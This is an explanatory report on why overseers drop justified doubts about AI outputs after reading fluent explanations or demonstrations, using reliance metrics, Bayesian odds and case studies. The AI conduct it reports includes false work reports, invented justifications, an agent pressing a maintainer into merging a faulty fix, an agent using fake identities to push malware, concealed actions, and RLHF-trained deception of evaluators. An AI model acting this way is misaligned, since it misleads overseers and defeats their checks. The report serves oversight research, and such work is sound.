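# How plausible explanations and demonstrations make overseers drop justified doubts about AI outputs

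## What does it mean to drop a justified doubt too soon?

When AI systems write software, summarise records or recommend decisions, a person or AI model often has to accept the output, reject it or look into it further. This report calls that person or model the *overseer*. Overseers often have good reason to doubt an output, but AI systems can quickly produce something that seems to answer the doubt, such as an explanation, a record of reasoning or a successful test run. Sometimes this does settle the doubt, but sometimes the overseer stops doubting even though nobody has checked anything.

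Suppose a programmer is reviewing the work of a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete software tasks. The agent was asked to correct the dates on an online shop's invoices. Its patch, the set of code changes it proposes, corrects the date function but also alters three lines in a file that controls how long customers stay logged in, which nobody had asked for. When the reviewer asks why, the agent replies in a clear paragraph that both features use the same clock function, and that without the login change, the date fix would log customers out early. The reviewer finds this sensible and approves the patch without running anything.

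The reviewer began with a *justified suspicion*, a doubt that the overseer's evidence supports, whether or not the output proves wrong. An edit to an unrelated file is evidence of trouble, though not strong evidence. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 successful coding-agent runs, undid each block of each patch separately and reran the tests to see whether any failed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. When the researchers probed those blocks, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by raising or swallowing an error on nearby inputs. However, most extra edits in these patches were additions that a reviewer might welcome, with 61% in test files and 13% in documentation. Human developers' patches also contained unneeded code, so the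 reviewer would have had reason to ask a colleague the same question.

*Premature resolution* is dropping a justified suspicion because of evidence that does not bear enough on whether the output is right. The agent's paragraph is evidence of this kind, because a language model can write an equally smooth defence of a bad edit. The paragraph may justify lowering the doubt a little, to the extent that such a paragraph is more likely to accompany a good patch than a bad one, but it does not settle whether the patch is right.

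*Proper resolution* means confirming or dismissing a suspicion using evidence that would probably look different if the output were wrong than if it were right. The reviewer could start the patched shop, log in and see whether the session ends when it should, which would probably reveal a broken login timer. Undoing the three lines and repeating the test would only show whether the agent's stated reason is true, and the edit could be botched even if it is. The definition includes "probably" because checks can mislead. In Goel and colleagues' work, the tests alone marked 33% of the code blocks in developers' own patches as unneeded, while a stricter check that also compared program behaviour marked only 3%.

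This distinction matters in practice because agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, a user had complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before other components needed them. The agent had made the edit, but the new code discarded every command it should have run because each one began with a comment. The user discovered the failure by restarting the server and seeing the same errors. Restarting the server properly tested the report in a way that rereading it more carefully would not have.

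Overseers commonly meet three kinds of evidence in place of a check of their own:

- An *after-the-fact explanation* is a justification written once the answer already exists, whatever process produced the answer. A language model generates it in reply to a question such as the reviewer's.
- A *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that a model generates on the way to its answer, and the overseer sees it in full or as a summary.
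- A *demonstration* is a run, test result, screenshot or example offered to show that an output or system works. Somebody, often the agent itself, picks the case, runs it and presents the result.

A demonstration's weak point is the choice of case. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture the intended behavior.

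### Four ways a doubt can end

An output is either right or wrong, and the overseer either keeps the doubt (by rejecting the output or investigating further) or drops it. For the patch, this gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer keeps the doubt | Reviewer drops the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Patch is wrong** | The faulty login edit stays out | The shop ships a broken login timer |
| **Patch is right** | A good fix waits or goes to waste | A good fix goes in |

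The top right cell is *overtrust*, accepting an output that is wrong. The bottom left cell, rejecting an output that is correct, is also a mistake, and a reviewer who never drops a doubt will make it constantly.

The bottom right cell is the awkward one. Suppose the login edit was fine. The reviewer approved a good patch and nothing bad followed, but the doubt was justified and the reviewer had no adequate reason to drop it. The reviewer would also have approved a faulty edit with an equally fluent defence. The reviewer's method was wrong and the good result was luck, but a tally of outcomes would count the approval as a success.

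*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a related distinction between two ways of judging reliance on AI. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than the person alone. Fok and Weld prefer the second standard, arguing that it makes little sense to call a visit to the world's best doctor inappropriate because the patient was unlucky.

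Strategy-graded reliance also suggests a defence of the reviewer, since approval may have been the best policy if this agent's patches are almost always sound and the reviewer's hunches are not. Fok gives the extreme case of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, where an unsure person should plainly defer. But the reviewer knew the agent's record before opening the patch. If that record was good enough to outweigh an unexplained change to the login file, the reviewer had no need to ask about the change. If it was not, approval depended on the paragraph, which could not justify it because the same paragraph could equally well have come with a bad edit.

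### Counting dropped doubts

To observe a dropped doubt, a researcher has to know that there was one. If a reviewer approves a bad patch, the approval alone does not show whether the agent's explanation overcame an objection or the reviewer never had one. To address this, a *two-step design* records a person's own judgement before showing the AI's advice, then asks for a final decision. Of the 22 experiments on reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this design.

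The simplest figure to come out of a two-step experiment is the *switch rate*: among cases where the overseer first disagreed with the AI, the share in which the overseer then adopted its answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's "reliance level" as the same quantity:

P(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own first answer)

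The switch rate excludes cases where a person agreed with the AI from the start, because those cases cannot show whether the AI had any influence. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted which university students would drop out, and the switch rate was 42.9%.

We can't tell from that number alone whether it is too high. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that neither agreeing with an AI nor switching towards its answer shows whether the reliance was appropriate. To judge that, we need to measure *discrimination*, which is how much more often an overseer accepts right outputs than wrong ones. In the invented figures below, two groups of reviewers each start by doubting 100 patches, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong, and then read the agent's explanations.

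| | Doubts dropped, right patches | Doubts dropped, wrong patches | Switch rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40% | 0 points |
| **Group B** | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40% | 80 points |

Both groups drop 40 doubts. Group A does no better than chance at choosing which ones to drop and lets 20 faulty patches through, while Group B drops only doubts about patches that were fine.

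Guo and colleagues' framework measures this difference. It compares real decisions with those of an ideal reasoner who has the same information, and splits the shortfall into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. If the information in each patch was enough for an ideal reasoner to sort all 100 correctly, then Group B, with 90 correct decisions, has a reliance loss of ten and no discrimination loss, because it dropped 40 doubts when it should have dropped 50. Group A, with 50 correct decisions, has the same reliance loss plus a discrimination loss of 40. Measuring only how often the reviewers deferred to the agent would miss this larger loss.

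When research finds that explanations lead people to accept more good outputs, it also matters whether they accept more bad ones. Suppose a new style of explanation moved Group A from accepting 20 good and 20 bad patches to accepting 30 of each. The reviewers would be no better at telling good patches from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in which the effect of explanations on how often people followed AI advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

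The published measure closest to keeping a justified doubt is *relative self-reliance*, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. It uses only the cases in which a person's first judgement was correct and the AI's advice was wrong:

relative self-reliance = (cases where the person kept the correct first judgement) ÷ (all cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice)

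A score of 1 means that the person never gave up a right answer after receiving wrong advice. In the invented example, Group A scores 30 out of 50, or 0.6, and Group B scores 1. A companion measure, relative AI reliance, takes the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the advice. Both measures are needed because a person who ignores all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

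Relative self-reliance is only a proxy for what happened with the patch. It counts correct first judgements, which may be guesses. When Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Before seeing any advice, they were right about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so many of the correct answers they later kept or gave up probably rested on little evidence. The measure also leaves out every justified doubt about an output that turned out to be right, so it misses reviewers whose careless approval happened to do no harm.

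### Trust and automation bias

Premature resolution concerns one doubt about one output, so a person can drop a doubt too soon without trusting AI much in general. Schemmer and colleagues follow earlier work on automation in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide the advice is the best option, or trust an adviser and refuse a particular recommendation.

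Surveys suggest that programmers who doubt AI output don't always act on the doubt. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval. Of these, 64.9% said they start with less trust in AI-authored requests than in human-authored ones. If they were still uncertain at the point of approval, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored request, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. So wariness does make people stricter, but fewer than half said they would block the AI-authored request, and people may overstate their own strictness. Care in one part of the job also does not guarantee care in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all generated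 code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking at it closely.

*Automation bias* is more closely related. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People then make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the system. A reviewer who saw that the automated checks had passed and never opened the list of changed files would be a clear case of automation bias, but not of dropping a doubt, because the reviewer never had one.

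Other definitions distinguish somewhat less clearly between never doubting an output and dropping a doubt about it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop searching for confirming evidence, which still sounds like an absence of doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes accepting recommendations "while disregarding contradictory information", and a person who disregards information may well have noticed it first. The everyday term "overreliance" is broader: Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) uses it for accepting an AI's recommendation even when it is wrong, whether or not the person doubted it earlier.

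The narrower distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. A prompt to inspect every changed file could help the reviewer who never opened the list. The reviewer in the invoice example had already found the login edit and asked a sensible question about it, but did not test the answer.

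## What do documented cases look like?

Few records of real incidents show the whole sequence: what raised the overseer's doubt, what reply they got, what anyone checked, and how the matter ended. Court rulings and official inquiries come closest, because the people involved answered questions under oath. The best-known AI case has such a record, but it doesn't quite support the usual account of what happened.

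### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, normally practised in state courts and had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". It produced excerpts from favourable rulings that did not exist. Schwartz quoted them in a brief, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed on 1 March 2023.

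When Schwartz asked ChatGPT about a ruling called *Varghese*, it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel (2023), did not find that this answer had settled an earlier doubt, although the story is usually told that way. Schwartz gave two conflicting accounts of the exchange. In May he implied that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he presented the cases to the court. In June he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion.

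A different doubt is better documented. Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. It is unclear from the opinion whether he searched before the March brief or before a later affidavit, but either way he then presented the case to the court without mentioning the failed search. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate most of the rulings either. Schwartz testified that he then thought of innocent reasons himself: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." ChatGPT made those reasons easier to believe by supplying text with judges' names, case captions and detailed facts. But a careful reader would have noticed that *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man about an overbooked flight.

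Other people checked the rulings. Judge Castel searched for them, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not genuine. Schwartz could have found out sooner, since he knew of free websites where people can look up a ruling by its citation. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

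Castel concluded that Schwartz had known facts that made it very likely the cases were fake and had "consciously avoided confirming that fact". On that reading, Schwartz declined to act on his doubt rather than losing it, so the episode is a weaker example of persuasion by an AI system than its fame suggests. LoDuca had no doubt to drop. He read none of the rulings before signing, trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, and testified that the possibility of fakes "never crossed my mind".

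Courts now often see invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of decisions about filings that relied on material an AI system had made up. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill (2026). The list roughly tripled in under ten months, though some of that growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder. It has no column for whether the filer had doubts beforehand.

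### The Madoff examinations

A financial fraud that didn't involve AI left a much fuller record of examiners' doubts and what became of them. Bernard Madoff ran a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money while claiming to earn steady returns by trading shares and options. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), conducted three examinations and two investigations related to his business without discovering the fraud. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, the agency's inspector general searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to find out what had gone wrong.

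In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, the SEC's inspector general, Kotz (2009), counted six substantive complaints about Madoff to the SEC from 1992 onwards. One listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". SEC examiners also came across emails in which another firm's employees had worked out that Madoff could not be trading options as he claimed, because the exchanges did not handle enough of them and it was inconceivable that he had found anyone to take the other side privately. The examiners read the emails as showing "some suspicion as to whether Madoff is trading at all".

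SEC examiners relied mostly on Madoff's own word. In two examinations in 2004 and 2005, they caught him in contradictions and either let these pass or asked him to explain, then accepted his answers "at face value" even when those answers seemed implausible. The enforcement staff who later took his testimony did much the same. In 1992, the SEC had wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, an independent body that could show whether trades had taken place, but staff accepted copies from Madoff, who could have faked them, instead of going to the company.

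Several people started on a proper check:

- One examination team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, for independent trading data. The team never sent it, saying that the data would take too long to review.
- In the other examination, an assistant director wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. The institution replied that his account had no transactions in the period. The assistant director did not follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.
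- Enforcement staff asked the industry body about Madoff's options positions on a particular date, learned that he had none, and took no further steps.

In the second and third of these, the independent evidence arrived and pointed towards fraud, so Madoff's fluency can't be the whole explanation. Kotz also blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and a narrow focus on front-running, a different offence in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders. A follow-up SEC review (2009) found that examiners had not understood how Madoff's firm executed, cleared and settled its supposed trades. Examiners closed both examinations with many questions unresolved, so some may have kept their doubts but stopped pursuing them.

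Kotz was also writing with hindsight, which makes warning signs look clearer. But several private firms studied the same signs at the time, without the power to demand records, and decided not to invest.

The failed examinations also helped investors drop their doubts. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them, even though the SEC had left its inquiries unfinished. Kotz's office was considering a requirement that examiners verify a sample of trades with an outside party whenever someone alleges fraud, similar to the rules for financial auditors.

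### Invented justifications from o3

Unlike Madoff, who had to think up his own answers, a language model can generate a new one in seconds. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and defended those claims when questioned. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on its own laptop, which it does not have. In 352 it invented justifications. These are counts of transcripts, not rates, and they show only that the model readily produced excuses, not whether an ordinary user would have believed them.

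User anecdotes give a little evidence on that. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* gathers complaints about the released version of o3. When one user asked for the sources behind a claim about scholarship candidates, the model cited private chats and in-person question sessions. Another user caught it inventing details about an Airbnb host, and in that case it admitted doing so.

The most telling complaint comes from a reader who spent about 90 minutes trying to complete a mundane task with the model's help. The instructions referred to buttons and functions that did not exist. Each time the reader objected, the model apologised, blamed an outdated version and described how the software "actually" worked. Eventually the reader found out that the task was impossible. The reader did check the instructions, in a sense, because every missing button showed that the latest one was wrong. But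 the reader considered each new explanation separately and took an hour and a half to conclude that the model was unreliable. "Silly of me to have trusted it so long", the reader wrote. This is a single anonymous recollection, but unlike the Transluce transcripts, it describes someone repeatedly dropping a doubt.

### The Fedora installer patch

In May 2026, developers of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, discovered that an AI agent had been using a contributor's accounts. Its proposals included a change to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), the description said the change would fix a bug that made installation fail, but the code preserved a start-up option that seemed unrelated to the bug. As with the invoice patch, this mismatch was a good reason to object.

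The agent answered objections with more generated text. Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality assurance, wrote that these justifications "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix" (accepting it into the program). Williamson later reviewed the account's history and judged the fix incorrect. The Anaconda team reversed it, but the Linux news site It's FOSS reports that two related changes had already gone out in a release. The contributor said someone had stolen his credentials, and Williamson could not tell who had been running the agent.

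This is probably the closest real match to the invoice example, but it is unclear whether the replies convinced the maintainer or wore them down. Williamson's word, "overwhelmed", could mean either, and a worn-down maintainer may still have had doubts after they stopped objecting. Another developer on the installer team said afterwards that the replies had seemed a bit weird but still plausible, and that the account had first looked like an eager new contributor, which suggests that persuasion played some part. The distinction affects the remedy, because a worn-down maintainer needs permission to close the discussion more than a better way of judging arguments.

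### A reviewer who went back to the code

Two months later, reviewers of another open-source project resisted a more determined effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cyber-security exercise with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In one run, an agent went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. It also created fake identities to press for the code's approval.

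Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student with no formal role in the decision, was the first to object. He warned the project's maintainer that the proposed change contained a dropper, a program that installs malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The account behind the change replied that the suspicious code was accidentally left over from private testing, altered it, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. A second account then claimed to have reviewed the change independently and found it useful.

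Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI agent, and he told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts made him begin to doubt his own conclusion. His doubt was reasonable, because if two people have separately examined some code and both think it harmless, their agreement is some evidence that it is. Here the same agent controlled both accounts, so the second opinion added nothing, but Demir could not tell that from the discussion.

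Demir settled the question without having to work out whom to believe. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and used Anthropic's model Claude to help evaluate it. This confirmed that the code was malicious. Seeing the code early also helped, because the agent later edited it to appear harmless, and a reviewer who opened only the latest version might have concluded that the warning was a mistake. While investigating, Demir found a second trap in another of the maintainer's projects, a hidden instruction aimed at the maintainer's AI coding assistant.

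The maintainer confirmed that the change contained a dropper and closed the request. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm, but it described the margin between failure and success in several cases as "narrow" because that margin depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. In this case, much of the vigilance came from a volunteer who tested the same code again after two apparent strangers had told him he was wrong. AISI also cautions that its permissive test conditions contributed to the agent's behaviour, and that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

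### Incidents that leave no record

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, has tried to collect such events systematically. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and acted to conceal its actions or avoid detection. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

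The figure of five is the most relevant to dropped doubts, but it describes what the agents did, not how users responded. "Could have fooled" is a judgement about a hypothetical reviewer. The catalogue has no count of real users who became suspicious, or of those who then accepted an explanation.

We also can't treat 25 out of 44 as a rate. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting after a quick look through more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so a company that discloses more will appear more often. The other two came anonymously from companies taking part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participants could redact information about themselves or withdraw without any public notice. METR acknowledges that companies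 may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

Cases of dropped doubts are even harder to collect. The fake rulings came to light because Avianca's lawyers looked for them, the Anaconda patch because Williamson read an account's history, and Madoff's fraud because he confessed. If the reviewer in the invoice example approves a faulty patch and nobody checks it again, there is no incident to report, and a sound patch would never cause one. Many doubts that people settle properly must also go unrecorded, since a reviewer who runs some code and rejects it is rarely reported on. Two-step experiments avoid this problem by recording people's first judgements, but almost nobody has a reason to do that in ordinary work.

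## How far should an explanation lower a doubt?

The reviewer of the invoice patch asked a sensible question and got a clear answer. How much that answer should lower the reviewer's doubt depends on estimates of how often a correct patch would come with an explanation this good and how often a wrong patch would. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, combines this ratio with the reviewer's earlier doubt to give the new level of doubt.

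Write E for the explanation. The rule gives the probability that the patch is right, and the probability that it is wrong, once the reviewer has seen E:

P(right | E) = P(E | right) × P(right) ÷ P(E)

P(wrong | E) = P(E | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes P(E), which would be hard to estimate, and leaves:

odds of right after E = odds of right before E × likelihood ratio

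The odds here are the chance that the patch is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the doubt unchanged, however good the explanation sounds.

### The invoice patch in numbers

Suppose the strange edit to the login file leaves the reviewer 60% sure that the patch is wrong. The odds that it is correct are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Coding agents explain themselves well, so suppose a correct patch comes with a plausible explanation 95% of the time and a wrong patch 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and multiplying the original odds by it gives new odds of 0.79. A plausible explanation therefore lowers the doubt from 60% to about 56%.

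Out of 1,000 patches like this one, 600 are wrong and 400 are right. Plausible explanations come with 480 of the wrong patches and 380 of the right ones. A reviewer who has read a plausible explanation is therefore looking at one of 860 patches, 480 of which are wrong.

| What the reviewer sees | Chance if the patch is right | Chance if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Doubt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
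| **A plausible explanation** | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 56% |
| **The same, as an optimist judges it** | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 14% |
| **A pass on a good test** | 95% | 5% | 19 | 7% |
| **No plausible explanation** | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 86% |

The optimist in the second row assumes that only 10% of wrong patches come with a plausible explanation. Given that assumption, the optimist correctly calculates a doubt of about 14%, almost as low as a good test would justify. Someone who approved all 860 patches on that basis would expect to ship about 120 faulty ones but would actually ship 480.

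Asking the agent was still worthwhile, because a muddled or evasive answer should raise the doubt to 86%, as the last row shows. But on these figures a reviewer learns very little from a good explanation, and agents nearly always give good ones.

Suppose the reviewer approves a patch only when the doubt is 10% or lower. Lowering a 60% doubt to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 13.5. For a plausible explanation to provide that, fewer than 8% of wrong patches could come with one, even if every right patch did. Asking for more explanations doesn't help much. Reaching the threshold would take about 15 plausible ones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19 and independent of the others. But explanations from the same model aren't independent, because a model that can write one good defence of a bad edit can probably write the next. The same problem applies to the replies the maintainer of the Fedora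 installer received, however many there may have been, because they all came from one account.

All these figures are invented, and the most important one, the 80%, is the hardest for a reviewer to guess. A software team could estimate it by collecting agents' explanations of patches later found to be faulty, mixing them with explanations of sound patches, and asking reviewers who don't know which is which to mark the plausible ones.

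### Why the ratio tends towards 1

When a colleague explains a code change clearly, we take it as a sign that they understand the code, since people usually struggle to explain what they don't understand. A language model's fluency depends much less on whether it is right, because it was trained on many good explanations and can produce text that reads like one for almost any change.

*The Bottom Line*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares two people writing about which of two boxes contains a diamond. The first lists all the boxes' distinguishing signs, works out the probabilities, and then writes at the bottom of the page that box B probably contains the diamond. The second, hired by the owner of one of the boxes, writes the conclusion first and then fills in reasons above it. The two pages may look alike, but the hired writer's conclusion depends on who paid, so it may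 be no evidence of where the diamond is. An after-the-fact explanation risks having the same flaw, because the patch already exists when the agent starts to defend it.

Selecting which facts to report further weakens an explanation as evidence, even when every statement is true. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer who must tell the truth but can leave facts out. To argue that a box contains a diamond, the arguer points out its blue stamp, which is in fact more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. But the listener doesn't know which other signs the arguer saw and left out.

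Suppose a reviewer thinks a patch is 60% likely to be wrong, and there are ten signs of a good patch, such as a small change or a comment that matches the code. Each sign appears in 90% of right patches and 50% of wrong ones, independently of the others. If the reviewer picks one sign in advance and finds it, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 and the doubt should fall to about 45%. If the agent instead looks through all ten and mentions one that is present, the doubt should stay at 60%, because 99.9% of wrong patches have at least one sign to mention.

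What the agent leaves out can matter more than what it mentions. If the reviewer knows that the agent always lists every good sign it finds, and a correct patch would usually have nine, then a list of only six is strong evidence against the patch. It should raise the reviewer's doubt to about 96%, even though all six points are true.

The economist Paul Milgrom worked out in 1981 how a wary buyer can exploit this. In his persuasion games, a seller knows how good a product is and can show proof or withhold it, but cannot lie. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller withholds, so the seller of the best product shows the proof. The buyer then infers that any seller who withholds proof does not have the best product, which gives the seller of the next best a reason to show it. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality, until only the seller of the worst product has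 nothing to gain by showing proof.

Milgrom's argument assumes that the buyer knows the seller has the information and that the seller's claims can be proved. Often neither is true for someone reviewing a coding agent's work. If the agent reports no test of the login timer, it may have run one that failed or never run one. Its claims may also be false. Yang and colleagues found false claims in more than a third of agents' work reports. The calculation with ten signs also assumes that the reviewer knows exactly how the agent selects what to mention. Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that the Bayesian treatment has mathematical problems of its own. In practice, it is usually easier for the reviewer to choose what to ask than to correct for how the agent selects what to report.

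### Training for approval

Developers may also lower the ratio unintentionally. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to score well on the predictions. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this process rewards the model for producing more of them.

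In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. For a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output.

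The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The table gives the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged to be right. The last two columns give the highest likelihood ratio an evaluator's approval could have had, assuming evaluators approved every right output.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | Best possible ratio, before | After |
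|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading, ratings of arguments** | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| **Reading, general chat preferences** | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| **Programming, two simple tests** | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

With a ratio of 1.5, a 60% doubt falls only to about 49%. So if the trained model's argument had convinced one of these readers, that would have justified a smaller drop in doubt than most people would suppose. In the first reading condition, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

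Carelessness does not seem to explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a student had written. On the reading task, the trained model was better at inventing convincing evidence. One evaluator who was shown made-up statistics commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that the reward for approval was the cause.

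The programming result is perhaps less surprising than it sounds. The researchers had noticed that students mostly wrote simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A model that learned to pass easy tests and fail hard ones was doing what it had been rewarded for. The models were also small and are now long out of date, so we can't use their false-positive rates to estimate the rate for a current coding agent. The experiment does establish that ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive, can make approval a worse guide to correctness.

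### Are false claims harder to defend?

Still, there is a good argument that the ratio should be well above 1. A false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because the defender has to invent facts instead of looking them up, keep them consistent and hope that nobody checks them. SEC examiners did catch Madoff contradicting himself. Before training, the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment also sometimes produced arguments for wrong answers that began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

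In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the argument more directly and on newer models. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so a model arguing for a theory was usually defending a false claim.

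GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for the theories as when arguing against them, which suggests that false claims are not much harder to defend than true ones. In the first study, which used a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger. The standard GPT-4o gave similar results.

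The model did lie more when it defended the false side. In the first study, 26.5% of its checkable claims for a theory were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of its claims against it. Costello and colleagues describe the persuasion as "truth-blind from the receiver's side". People could have used the false claims to tell the two sides apart, but they couldn't check a dozen factual claims while they were chatting.

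Then the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by about 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one, roughly a third of the earlier effect. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it. So false claims are harder to defend when the arguer has to stick to the truth, but not impossible, because a model can still pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, as Yudkowsky's clever arguer does.

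Some models seem to apply this limit without being instructed to. In the last study, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction, made false claims 40.7% of the time, and raised belief by 23.2 points. A persuasive case from a model like GPT-5.2 would be real evidence, but a reader would need to know beforehand which kind of model produced it.

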